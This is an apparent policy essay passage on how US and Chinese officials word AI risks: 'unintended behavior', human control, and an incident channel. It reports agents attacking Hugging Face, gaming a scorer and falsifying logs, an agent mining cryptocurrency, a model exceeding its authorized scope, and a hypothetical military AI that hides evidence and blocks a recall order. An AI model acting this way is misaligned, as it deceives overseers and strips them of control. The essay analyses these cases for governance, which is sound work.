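- "Issues" could mean a robot that takes two seconds too long to stop, or one that nobody can ever stop.
- "Relating to" leaves open whether poor alignment causes the trouble or merely has something to do with it.
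- "Human intent" does not specify which human.

In the next sentence, the Bletchley Declaration attributes these issues partly to capabilities that are hard to predict because people do not fully understand them. This wording makes human ignorance the problem and avoids suggesting that a system might have aims of its own. The declaration is franker about the possible severity, referring to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

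The word "alignment" appears only once in the declaration, and not in the passage on what developers should do. That passage encourages them to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control. A developer could do all of this by finding out what a model can do, without examining what it tends to do. Ability doesn't always predict behavior, since a model that is excellent at hacking may never attack anyone unasked, while a weaker one may attack whenever it gets stuck.

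In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a contributor gave the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it does not allude to an AI takeover. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, an academic said that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined". This vagueness probably helped the drafters, since a government commits itself to little by accepting a term whose meaning researchers have not settled.

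Accepting the Bletchley sentence evidently did not commit Beijing to taking the problem seriously in talks, as the Americans found in Geneva six months later.

### Off switches and research programs

The US Department of Defense has used this kind of language since 2020, when it adopted ethical principles for AI. Under its "governable" principle, the department promised to keep the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It repeated the promise word for word in a 2021 memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*.

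An earlier version from the Defense Innovation Board, the department's outside advisers, was more specific. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* referred to "unintended escalatory or other behavior", meaning above all conduct that could turn a standoff into a war. It also mentioned that a person or an automatic mechanism might disengage the system. The department dropped both details. The remaining wording is easier to offer a rival because it covers a faulty supply program as well as a drone that starts shooting.

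The principle requires some preparation, since somebody has to build the off switch before anything goes wrong. But "deployed" leaves out systems in training or testing, and "demonstrate" means nobody has to act until a system has visibly misbehaved.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on interpretability, control and robustness (a system's ability to withstand attempts to trick it). In it, the White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and limits its use where lives are at stake. The White House proposed a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An administration that rejected most regulation could support this because it treated the problem as one to solve by investing in a scientific breakthrough. An official who wanted to discuss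 misalignment with China could quote the section without departing from Trump's policy.

### Loss of control in China's framework

Chinese drafters use much more dramatic language in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, quotes a passage in which they do not rule out that AI may make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. It could then be "vying with humanity for control". Neither the Pentagon's principles nor the AI Action Plan is this blunt.

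The passage commits Beijing to less than it seems to. It places the danger in the future and ties it to self-awareness, but an agent can delete its logs without being self-aware. An official who was waiting for a machine to become self-aware could look at the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that the risk had not arrived yet.

The framework's practical advice is closer to ordinary engineering. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 2.0 to an instruction manual and mentions kill switches and version rollback, which means returning to an earlier copy of a system when a new one goes wrong. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which collects the framework's entries on loss of control in Chinese and English, includes a recommendation that developers regularly test whether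 a model could bring a risk of loss of control. This measure matters more for misalignment, and it would have developers look for the risk before anything happened. The new guiding principle on preventing loss of control also calls for "value alignment".

Yet to build an international consensus on loss of control, the drafters start with limits on the use of AI around nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, to prevent misuse. Sheehan and Singer cite a more encouraging reading by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who thinks the new version of the framework brought the possibility of AI "evolving uncontrollable behavior" into policy. The framework isn't binding, but Hong's comments show that a Chinese expert can discuss the subject openly.

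Li Qiang, the law scholar who wrote the glossary (not China's premier), found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, so he proposed one. Under his definition, control is lost if a system does not operate according to "human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so a misaligned model would count as out of control even if its developers could switch it off immediately. This is broader than the usual meaning.

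Li also quotes a 2025 white paper on AI agents that lists "objective-function misalignment" among the causes of "behavioral loss of control". An objective function is the formula that scores a system's results in training. Chinese engineers thus already have a term for one source of misalignment that doesn't involve self-awareness or an American theory. But the white paper's definition of behavioral loss of control requires unpredictable physical consequences, so it might not apply to a break-in at a data company.

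### Unintended by whom?

Li's English text uses "human-intended", but his Chinese word, *yuqi*, is closer to "expected". The difference could matter in an agreement, because a promise to deal with "unexpected" behavior might excuse a developer from acting on a problem it had foreseen. OpenAI, for example, saw its models cheat in training, so it had some reason to expect more cheating, although it did not intend any.

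None of these texts specifies whose intention counts, either. If a student in Shanghai asks an American chatbot to summarize a banned book and it does so accurately, the developer and the student are satisfied, but the Chinese government is not. If governments decide what is intended, a promise to correct unintended behavior becomes a promise to censor chatbots, which American negotiators would refuse. Washington also has political expectations, as Trump showed in July 2025 with an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

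If "unintended" means unintended by the user, the term gives odd results in a different way. When a thief asks a chatbot for help robbing a bank, a refusal would be unintended behavior and helping would not.

The developer's intention is the most workable standard. ROME's cryptocurrency mining and the attack on Hugging Face both violate it, and it does not depend on either country's politics. However, a developer may intend something harmful, such as a hidden instruction to favor its own products, or may claim after something has gone wrong that it had meant the system to behave that way. A written description of what the system may do, completed before testing begins, would address the second problem. OpenAI must have had some standard of this kind for GPT-6.1 Astra, or it could not have found that the model exceeded its authorized scope.

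### Four kinds of unintended behavior

Even if everyone agrees to go by the developer's intention, the phrase covers at least four kinds of trouble.

An ordinary bug is a mistake in the software or settings around a model. In August 2025 a faulty server setting made Anthropic's Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company fixed the problem in early September by reverting the setting.

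Engineers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a badly specified goal by satisfying the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, from Cisco, which sells AI security products, classifies the Hugging Face break-in as reward hacking combined with actions beyond the limits of the test. Many agents recognized that their actions were out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the scorer.

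A model has a learned aim that differs from the intended one when training has left it with a goal that it pursues even when doing so does not improve its score. Cisco calls something similar "goal drift", provided that no outside instruction explains the new objective. If an attacker or a poisoned document introduced the objective, Cisco calls it goal hijacking. ROME's cryptocurrency mining is the most likely recent example of such a learned aim, but the evidence does not establish why the agent did it. It may have learned that extra resources are useful for many tasks, or it may have stumbled into mining while trying out its tools.

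Deliberate concealment means that a model acts to keep people from finding out what it is doing. This requires that its actions depend on what people would see, not that it be conscious. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters, the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The four kinds can occur together, as reward hacking and concealment did in July. But they call for different repairs:

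| Kind of behavior | Likely repair | How developers could tell that it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | Undo the change | The fault disappears |
| Exploiting a badly specified goal | Correct the scoring and train again | The model does the task properly, although it may have found another loophole |
| A learned aim that differs from the intended one | Retrain the model | Hard to tell, because the aim may show itself only in some situations |
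| Deliberate concealment | Retrain the model and keep logs it cannot alter | Good behavior in a test proves little |

A company that reported "unintended behavior" after its model falsified logs would be telling the truth, but officials in the other capital might picture something as minor as the stray Thai characters.

### What a patch leaves behind

A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a model may be disposed to cheat before anyone gives it a task it cannot solve honestly. "Behavior" normally means what has already happened, so a duty to correct unintended behavior begins only after the model has acted on the disposition, although correcting it earlier would do the most good.

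The phrase "unintended behavior" also encourages people to think that a problem is solved once they have fixed the behavior they saw. The safeguards around the public version of ChatGPT, for instance, are very effective against attacks on infrastructure, and any sensible company would apply them. But OpenAI's models evidently still had the tendency toward such attacks when the safeguards were absent.

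Retraining changes the model more deeply, but its success is harder to judge. A retrained model may behave better partly because it detects that it is being tested, as OpenAI's o3 may have done. Version rollback works for a faulty setting because developers know which version came before the fault. But if a model learned to cheat gradually over months of training, the earlier version may have a weaker form of the same tendency.

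"Unintended behavior" also doesn't indicate how serious a problem is. Apollo Research has proposed a scale that runs from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. Deviation is close to what most people would understand by unintended behavior. A negotiator who wanted to keep the engineering tone could borrow this scale, so that a company would at least have to report whether an incident was a deviation or something worse.

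Still, this wording has an advantage over talk of terrorists or customer confidence because it places the fault in the AI system. Investigators would have to examine the model and its training even if no criminal was involved and no customer had complained. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution drew the same distinction for VOA, separating deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research. Her second category includes research, so it would cover a model its developer never meant to sell.

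### Research that rivals can share

If both governments treat unintended model behavior as an engineering problem, their engineers might work on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four risks of such cooperation. Joint work could make AI everywhere more capable, help the rival more than oneself, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

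They then compared four areas of research and judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise against cooperating on the harder two.

| Area | What researchers would share | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Easier: inspectors can confirm what both sides already know |
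| Protocols | Agreed procedures and good practice | Easier: the parties write down existing knowledge |
| Infrastructure | Computers and software for safety research | Harder: the same tools can serve other purposes |
| Evaluations | Methods for testing what models can do | Harder: some methods also make models perform better |

Verification is easier because it can be narrow. If a developer claims to have trained a model on a particular set of data, an inspector can check that claim without asking what other data the company owns. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data center may notice how its security works, and a rival could weaken the verification tool to fake compliance later. The researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying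 people who find flaws.

Evaluations are harder because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Sharing such a trick with a rival helps it build a better model. Tests of hacking skills also reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own networks.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the exchange to find hidden dispositions. To learn whether an agent will attack outsiders when it gets stuck, a tester may have to give it difficult hacking tasks and let it use its full abilities, and neither government would want the other to watch that. The exchange Bessent described on 10 November will be easier if it is limited to "best practices", which count as protocols in the study's terms. For instance, the two sides could agree that testers should disguise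 some tests as real work, without showing each other the tasks.

The study also suggests a less sensitive way to work on concealment. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI models, including their resistance to subversion by a model, without the same risks as evaluating models directly. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both plant a falsified log in a harmless test program and compare how often their monitors notice it.

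An older precedent for sharing a safeguard with a rival dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Americans could explain the principle without revealing how their bombs worked. A method for protecting an agent's logs might be equally easy to explain.

Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on argument and historical examples and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. None listed a Chinese institution as an employer. Beijing might worry more than they expect about verification, which could put foreign inspectors near its data centers, and less about evaluations, from which it might learn a good deal.

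### The test cases, and a sentence that would cover more

If the two governments promised only to "correct AI systems that show unintended behavior", the promise would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-6.1 Astra and ROME, provided that "unintended" means unintended by the developer and the promise is not limited to deployed systems. Neither the wording about outsiders nor the one about customer confidence would cover all three.

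The promise might have applied early enough to help Hugging Face, since one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack. But OpenAI could have kept the promise by closing the board, and the agents would still have been preoccupied with the scorer. Alibaba could have blocked ROME's connection to the outside address, and OpenAI could have corrected the particular tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, then released it on schedule.

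"Unintended behavior" fits the espionage campaign less well. Claude's behavior was unintended in the sense that Anthropic did not intend Claude to help with an attack, but Claude was doing what the hackers wanted. American officials would have good reason to avoid the phrase here, because it shifts attention from the hackers to the model they deceived.

A slightly longer promise would do more:

> Each government will ask its developers to write down what an AI system is meant to do, and to look for any tendency to do otherwise during training, testing and use, including when the system has no sign that anyone is watching. Developers should find the cause before they give the system more freedom.

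The main change, from "behavior" to "tendency", requires developers to look for problems that have not happened yet. The written description determines whose intention counts. The duty covers internal models because it applies during training and testing, and it covers weaker agents such as ROME because it applies to any AI system. A duty to find the cause would have made it harder for OpenAI to close the message board and then go ahead with a hacking evaluation under reduced safeguards.

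This would probably add little political difficulty, because each government would deal only with its own developers and neither would have to reveal a test or a model. China's framework already recommends regular tests for loss of control. The word "ask" would let American officials say that they had not agreed to regulation. "Tendency" does not imply self-awareness, and an engineer might use it about a bridge that sways.

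The word "ask" is also the sentence's main weakness, since a company could decline. Even a willing company may be unable to find the cause, because researchers still understand little of what happens inside a model. The sentence implies that the system should then get no more freedom. A developer with a release date and a close competitor would therefore be tempted to decide that it had found the cause.

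## Human control as a shared principle

The US and Chinese governments have both endorsed the broad principle that people must stay in control of AI, but neither president has promised to have models checked for tendencies their developers never intended. Few officials will argue against the principle, partly because "control" can mean a general signing an order, an engineer being able to switch off a machine, or a political party deciding what a chatbot may say.

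### From Lima to Shenzhen

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) says that people should control that decision "instead of AI", which makes the choice between a person and a machine explicit. Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement followed months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

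Washington probably gave up little by making the promise. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon had already committed the United States to keeping a person "in the loop", and few leaders would want the public to think they had let a computer control their missiles.

It is also a narrow promise. A president's decision depends on radar warnings, satellite images and estimates of what the enemy will do next, and AI could produce all of these without anyone breaking the agreement. The 2022 review covered the steps that inform a president's decision as well as the decision itself.

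In 2026 Xi called for human control over every AI system at all times, which goes further than the Lima sentence about a single decision. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, an article by Zhang (2026) in the Party newspaper People's Daily, quotes his July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, and called for close attention to its "endogenous" and "derivative" risks and for action against misuse. In Shenzhen on 19 November he told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", Global Times reports.

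Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, groups endogenous risks, which arise inside the technology, with risks from applications. His examples are chatbots that invent facts, misuse of data and deepfakes. He puts systems that go out of control under derivative risks, next to malicious misuse. Zhang doesn't speak for Xi, but his article shows that a Chinese official can explain the formula at length without considering whether a model might have the wrong aims, even though readers might expect endogenous risks to include such misalignment.

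### What Bessent and Trump said afterwards

On 20 November, Bessent described a different agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted people to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. The second wording would apply only to the start of a large attack, while the first would also cover smaller decisions, such as a drone's choice of route.

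Both versions require only that people be "involved", which is weaker than having control. A lieutenant who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him is involved, but he isn't exercising much control. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have weighed every word, but there is no written statement, as VOA noted, to check his wording against. The Global Times report on the meeting, which relies on Xinhua, does not mention a military agreement.

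The same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", so he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump was under pressure over the November outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he may have been addressing worried Americans more than Xi.

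At the Shenzhen summit Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. He was using "control" to mean what governments do to an industry, so an American negotiator may find it easier to get the president to accept "guardrails", or a human being who is "involved", than Xi's formula. Trump might see no contradiction between opposing globalist regulation and agreeing to guardrails, since two presidents would be setting them between themselves, not taking rules from an international body.

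### *Anquan*, *kekong* and *shikong*

Xi's formula has its own ambiguities in Chinese. Officials often pair *anquan* (safety or security) with *kekong* (controllable), as in Zhang's title, which uses *anquan kekong*. An official can use the phrase to talk about keeping a robot from crushing its operator or keeping foreign spies out of a network.

*Kekong* ("controllable") does not specify who has control. In 2014 China's banking regulator said banks should use information technology that was *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable"). American companies, which seemed to read "controllable" as controllable by China, complained that this favored Chinese suppliers.

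The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for making AI safer, more controllable, more reliable and fairer. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. Beijing could therefore judge an American chatbot that criticized one-party rule to fall short of these standards, even if its developer could switch it off at any moment.

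*Shikong* means losing control or being out of control, and Chinese speakers also use it for a skidding car. The Tsinghua CISS glossary applies the term both to something that does not behave as people want, such as a misaligned model, and to the people who can no longer control it.

China's defense ministry has used *shikong* about war. In March 2026 a journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon wanted American technology companies to let the military use their AI without restriction. The ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026) translates *shikong* as "technological runaway" in its English headline. Jiang objected to giving algorithms power over life and death and to letting AI influence decisions about war too much. The second objection goes further than Lima, because a machine can influence a decision that a person still makes. However, Jiang was criticizing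 the American military, so his answer is weak evidence of how China's own forces behave.

### The security minister's article

In September, the Los Angeles Times reported a warning about runaway AI from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. An American official told the newspaper that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. This suggested that the two governments might share that fear.

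Chen's list of dangers gives a different impression. He published the article on 13 September in China Cyberspace, a magazine of the country's internet regulator. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) sets out the six risks he named:

- "hostile forces" that spread political rumors with deepfakes and automated accounts;
- cheaper and faster hacking, with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples;
- espionage and leaks of data;
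- countries that use their lead in AI to hold others back;
- strain on law and public order, for instance when nobody is clearly responsible for an automated decision;
- a change in how armies fight.

None of these is a model that escapes its developers to pursue its own aims. Chen comes closest when he mentions opaque algorithms and a popular open-source agent tool, nicknamed "lobster", but the tool's risk is that it can let another person take over the user's device.

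Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, contrasts Chen's concerns with the American debate about AI escaping human control. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks Beijing will never trade political security for an international safety agreement. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) also says Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry.

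Chen's remedies make his meaning clearer. According to United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), he begins with the Party's overall leadership, including its management of the internet and data. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his proposal for a platform to monitor AI risks but omits the part about the Party, so a foreign diplomat who read only the English summary could easily miss what kind of control he had in mind. Chen also wants China to treat AI as a strategic industry, according to Cowhig's translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), and is not asking anyone to slow down.

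Political and technical control overlap. A Party that wants every chatbot to follow its line needs models that accept correction, and a model that resisted correction would alarm Chen as much as it would an engineer. But an official checking for political control will read what a chatbot writes about Taiwan, and a coding agent that deletes its logs could pass that check every time.

Chen is also only one minister, and his view may reflect his particular job. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that loss of control over AI was appearing more often in official Chinese speeches and documents, and that Beijing was watching cases such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely. The Chinese government evidently has both concerns, and Xi's formula is broad enough to cover either.

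### Who decides, and who can stop it

The Lima statement and Bessent's account both contain a rule that people must not hand certain decisions over to a machine. A government can follow this rule by giving its staff the right orders. But even if everyone follows those orders, the government can be wrong about whether people are able to stop a system.

An airline pilot delegates much of the flying to an autopilot but can switch it off, so she gives up decisions without losing control. It is harder to picture someone who makes the decision but cannot stop the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

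Suppose a navy has an AI system to advise its commanders. The developers trained it in simulated wars and scored it by how few of the navy's ships sank. Striking early saved ships, and there was no penalty for starting an unwanted war. The system therefore learned to favor early strikes, which its developers did not intend. It also learned that officers usually agree when it sounds certain and gives them little time to decide.

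One night a neighboring country's warships approach a disputed strait.

1. The system has a public notice saying that the ships are on a routine exercise, but leaves it out of its summary.
2. It puts the chance of an attack at 94 percent and offers the commander three options, all of them strikes, with four minutes to choose.
3. She reads the summary, asks a question, picks the most limited strike and signs the order. The system passes it to a group of armed drones.
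4. Ten minutes later a colleague finds the notice, and she orders the drones back. In training, the system lost points whenever an officer called off an attack. It treats her message as an enemy trick and does not pass it on.

Nobody was able to stop the system, yet a human was involved before the launch, as Bessent's sentence requires. The same events would also have complied with the Lima sentence if the weapons had been nuclear and the officer had been a president.

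A separate radio link to the drones would have solved the recall problem, but it would not have helped with the misleading summary, because the commander had no reason to use the link until her colleague found the notice. OpenAI had a similar problem in July.

Commanders have always depended on advisers who could be mistaken or ambitious, and nobody says that those commanders have lost control of their staffs. Depending on an AI model is similar up to a point, but a general can ask a second aide who sees things differently. If every headquarters uses the same model, any slant in its advice reaches every commander at once.

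Human approval can still prevent a disaster when the person has some independent way to check, which the commander in the strait lacked. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar did not confirm it.

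Petrov also had very little time. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI partly to act faster than its adversaries, and he worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. That speed would leave an officer like Petrov little chance to doubt them.

### The test cases

| Event | Had anyone handed over the decision to do harm? | Could people stop the system? |
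|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | No, the hackers chose to attack | Yes, once Anthropic noticed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, the agents attacked without orders | Not while OpenAI was unaware of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No harm reported | Yes, OpenAI kept it from release |
| ROME | No, the agent began mining without orders | Yes, once the developers traced the traffic |

A rule about delegation fits these four cases poorly because nobody in them had formally delegated a harmful decision. A rule that only specifies which decisions people must keep may not cover a machine that makes a decision nobody delegated to it. Bessent's version covers even less, since none of the cases was clearly a military operation.

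Even the espionage campaign would satisfy a requirement for human involvement, because the hackers, who should not have been in control, made its important decisions themselves.

Xi's formula covers the break-in at Hugging Face, because "always" rules out a lapse of several days. It may also cover ROME, if control requires a system to behave as people wish. If control only requires that people can step in, ROME was out of control only until its developers worked out where the traffic was coming from. On this second reading, the formula would not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which strayed beyond its authorized scope in tests but stayed under OpenAI's control throughout.

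### Does keeping control include testing for it?

A supporter of Xi's formula could answer that it already contains a duty to test, because a government cannot "ensure" that AI stays under human control without checking. On this view, the formula would cover the GPT-6.1 Astra case, since OpenAI discovered the problem by testing.

Zhang draws much the same conclusion from Xi's speech. He calls for safety evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and for better ways to recognize abnormal behavior. He also wants high-risk systems to leave records that auditors can check, and safety requirements to run from a model's development to its retirement, which would include the period before release. The Tsinghua glossary supports him too, because it treats control as requiring a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct its course.

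Some of these tests would be fairly simple. In an exercise, planners could mix 40 deliberately wrong recommendations with 360 sound ones and see which ones an officer rejects. If she rejects 18 of the sound ones and 2 of the wrong ones, she is rejecting 5 percent of each, and her signature adds no protection. If she rejects 30 of the wrong ones, she is catching three in four. Engineers could also order an unannounced recall during the exercise and time how long the system takes to carry it out. However, a model that recognizes the exercise might comply then but not in a war.

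The argument from "ensure" is weaker for the Lima wording and for Bessent's account, because a government can require a person to sign every launch order without learning anything about the AI system that advises that person. Negotiators who wanted testing would have to add it explicitly.

Even under Xi's formula, each government could claim that it already tests AI systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Trump administration came to accept a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models over the summer, and that China has a similar process. Chinese officials might cite tests of a chatbot's political responses, and American officials might cite tests of a model's hacking ability. A more useful text would require testers to find out whether operators notice when a system departs from its instructions and whether they can then stop it.

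A specific test is politically riskier because a system can fail it. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. An American official who published a failed shutdown test would strengthen the case for a pause, and a Chinese official with the same result would have to tell Xi that AI had not always remained under human control.

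## Incidents as a wording that leaves the cause open

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for "incidents", a word that lets an official report an event without saying what caused it or who was at fault. Both governments have a practical reason to decide how they would talk about an AI agent breaking into another country's computers, because such an event is harder to hide than a failed shutdown test.

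### The two texts of September 2026

The two governments published separate accounts of Xi's state visit. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese one followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each has on AI:

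| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree[d] on the establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

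The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft, and most of the differences are small. The Americans wrote as if the dialogue already existed. Two days later, China's Commerce Ministry agreed that the first session had taken place, within the trade talks led by He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

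The wording "risks and benefits" gives a Chinese official something to discuss besides restrictions. It also lets the two sides spend a whole meeting on AI for hospitals and farms and still do what they promised.

Both texts describe a future channel that the two sides "agreed to establish". But Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that he understood it was already running (*中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026). In mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still described a hotline as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to advance.

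### SI or AI

Trump objects to the word "artificial" because he thinks it means fake. On 29 September he signed an order telling the US government to say "super intelligence" instead, CCTV reports. The White House had already presented the term as one Trump and Xi had agreed on, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said China "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. That does not mean China has adopted the wording, and the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

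In a single signed document, officials would have had to choose a term or print both. With two texts, Trump can tell Americans that Xi accepted his term, while Chinese readers see no change. Washington and Beijing have handled larger disagreements similarly. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, each side stated its own position on Taiwan, though both positions appeared in the same document.

The name could affect what people report. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. If "SI incidents" covered only such systems, nothing that has happened so far would count, including the break-in at Hugging Face. This narrow reading is wrong, because the Trump administration uses the term for all AI, but a company might adopt it to avoid reporting an embarrassing event.

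### From "notification mechanism" to "communication channel"

Bessent had asked for something more definite, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said on 20 September, after meeting He Lifeng, that the United States had proposed it. Before the New York talks, he had spoken only of "avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He also said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

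The texts published five days later are weaker. They replace the notification mechanism, which implies a duty to notify, with a communication channel, which can exist for years without anyone using it. They also drop the phrase "national security", which widens the range of events the two sides might discuss but removes the only hint of when a government ought to call.

The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan offers a possible reason in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). He thinks the unresolved dispute is over who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, and whether one side may set the threshold alone. Wang is not an official, but his explanation is plausible, because a Chinese negotiator would not want Washington to decide which Chinese events Beijing must report.

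Beijing also had to avoid appearing to have accepted an American idea. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the arrangement was closer to Washington's narrow approach than to the broad international rules China prefers. Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* (2026). He could also have cited Xi, who had called in July for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American research institute MIRI.

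A communication channel appeals to Washington because it slows nobody down. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He could accept a channel without changing his mind about that.

"Incident" is convenient for both governments because it leaves the cause open. Suppose a hospital's network fails after an AI agent gets into it. A criminal may have sent the agent, an engineer may have given it the wrong address, or the agent may have been pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. An official can report the incident before anyone knows which of these happened. The Chinese word, *shijian*, is just as broad and can mean almost any event. If the drafters had used *shigu*, "accident", they would have left out deliberate attacks.

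The United States and the Soviet Union also left the cause open in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or "other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The word "unexplained" means officials don't have to wait for an explanation before they call. But the 1971 agreement also specified what kind of event required a call and how soon, and the September texts specify neither.

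Much of the political difficulty returns when someone has to use the channel. An American official who tells Beijing that an American agent is inside a Chinese power company admits that the agent escaped its developer's control, whatever word he uses. He can guess how Chinese television might treat the news, because CCTV has already presented OpenAI's break-ins as examples of AI crossing the line.

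### What should count

The Straits Times reports that Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in November whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. The Shenzhen summit did not publicly settle these questions. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

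Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson would also count unexpected behavior during research, and she wants both leaders told quickly if an event affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

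An agent that quietly reads files on a government server would count under Triolo's threshold as soon as it got in, but might not count under Chan's until it damaged something.

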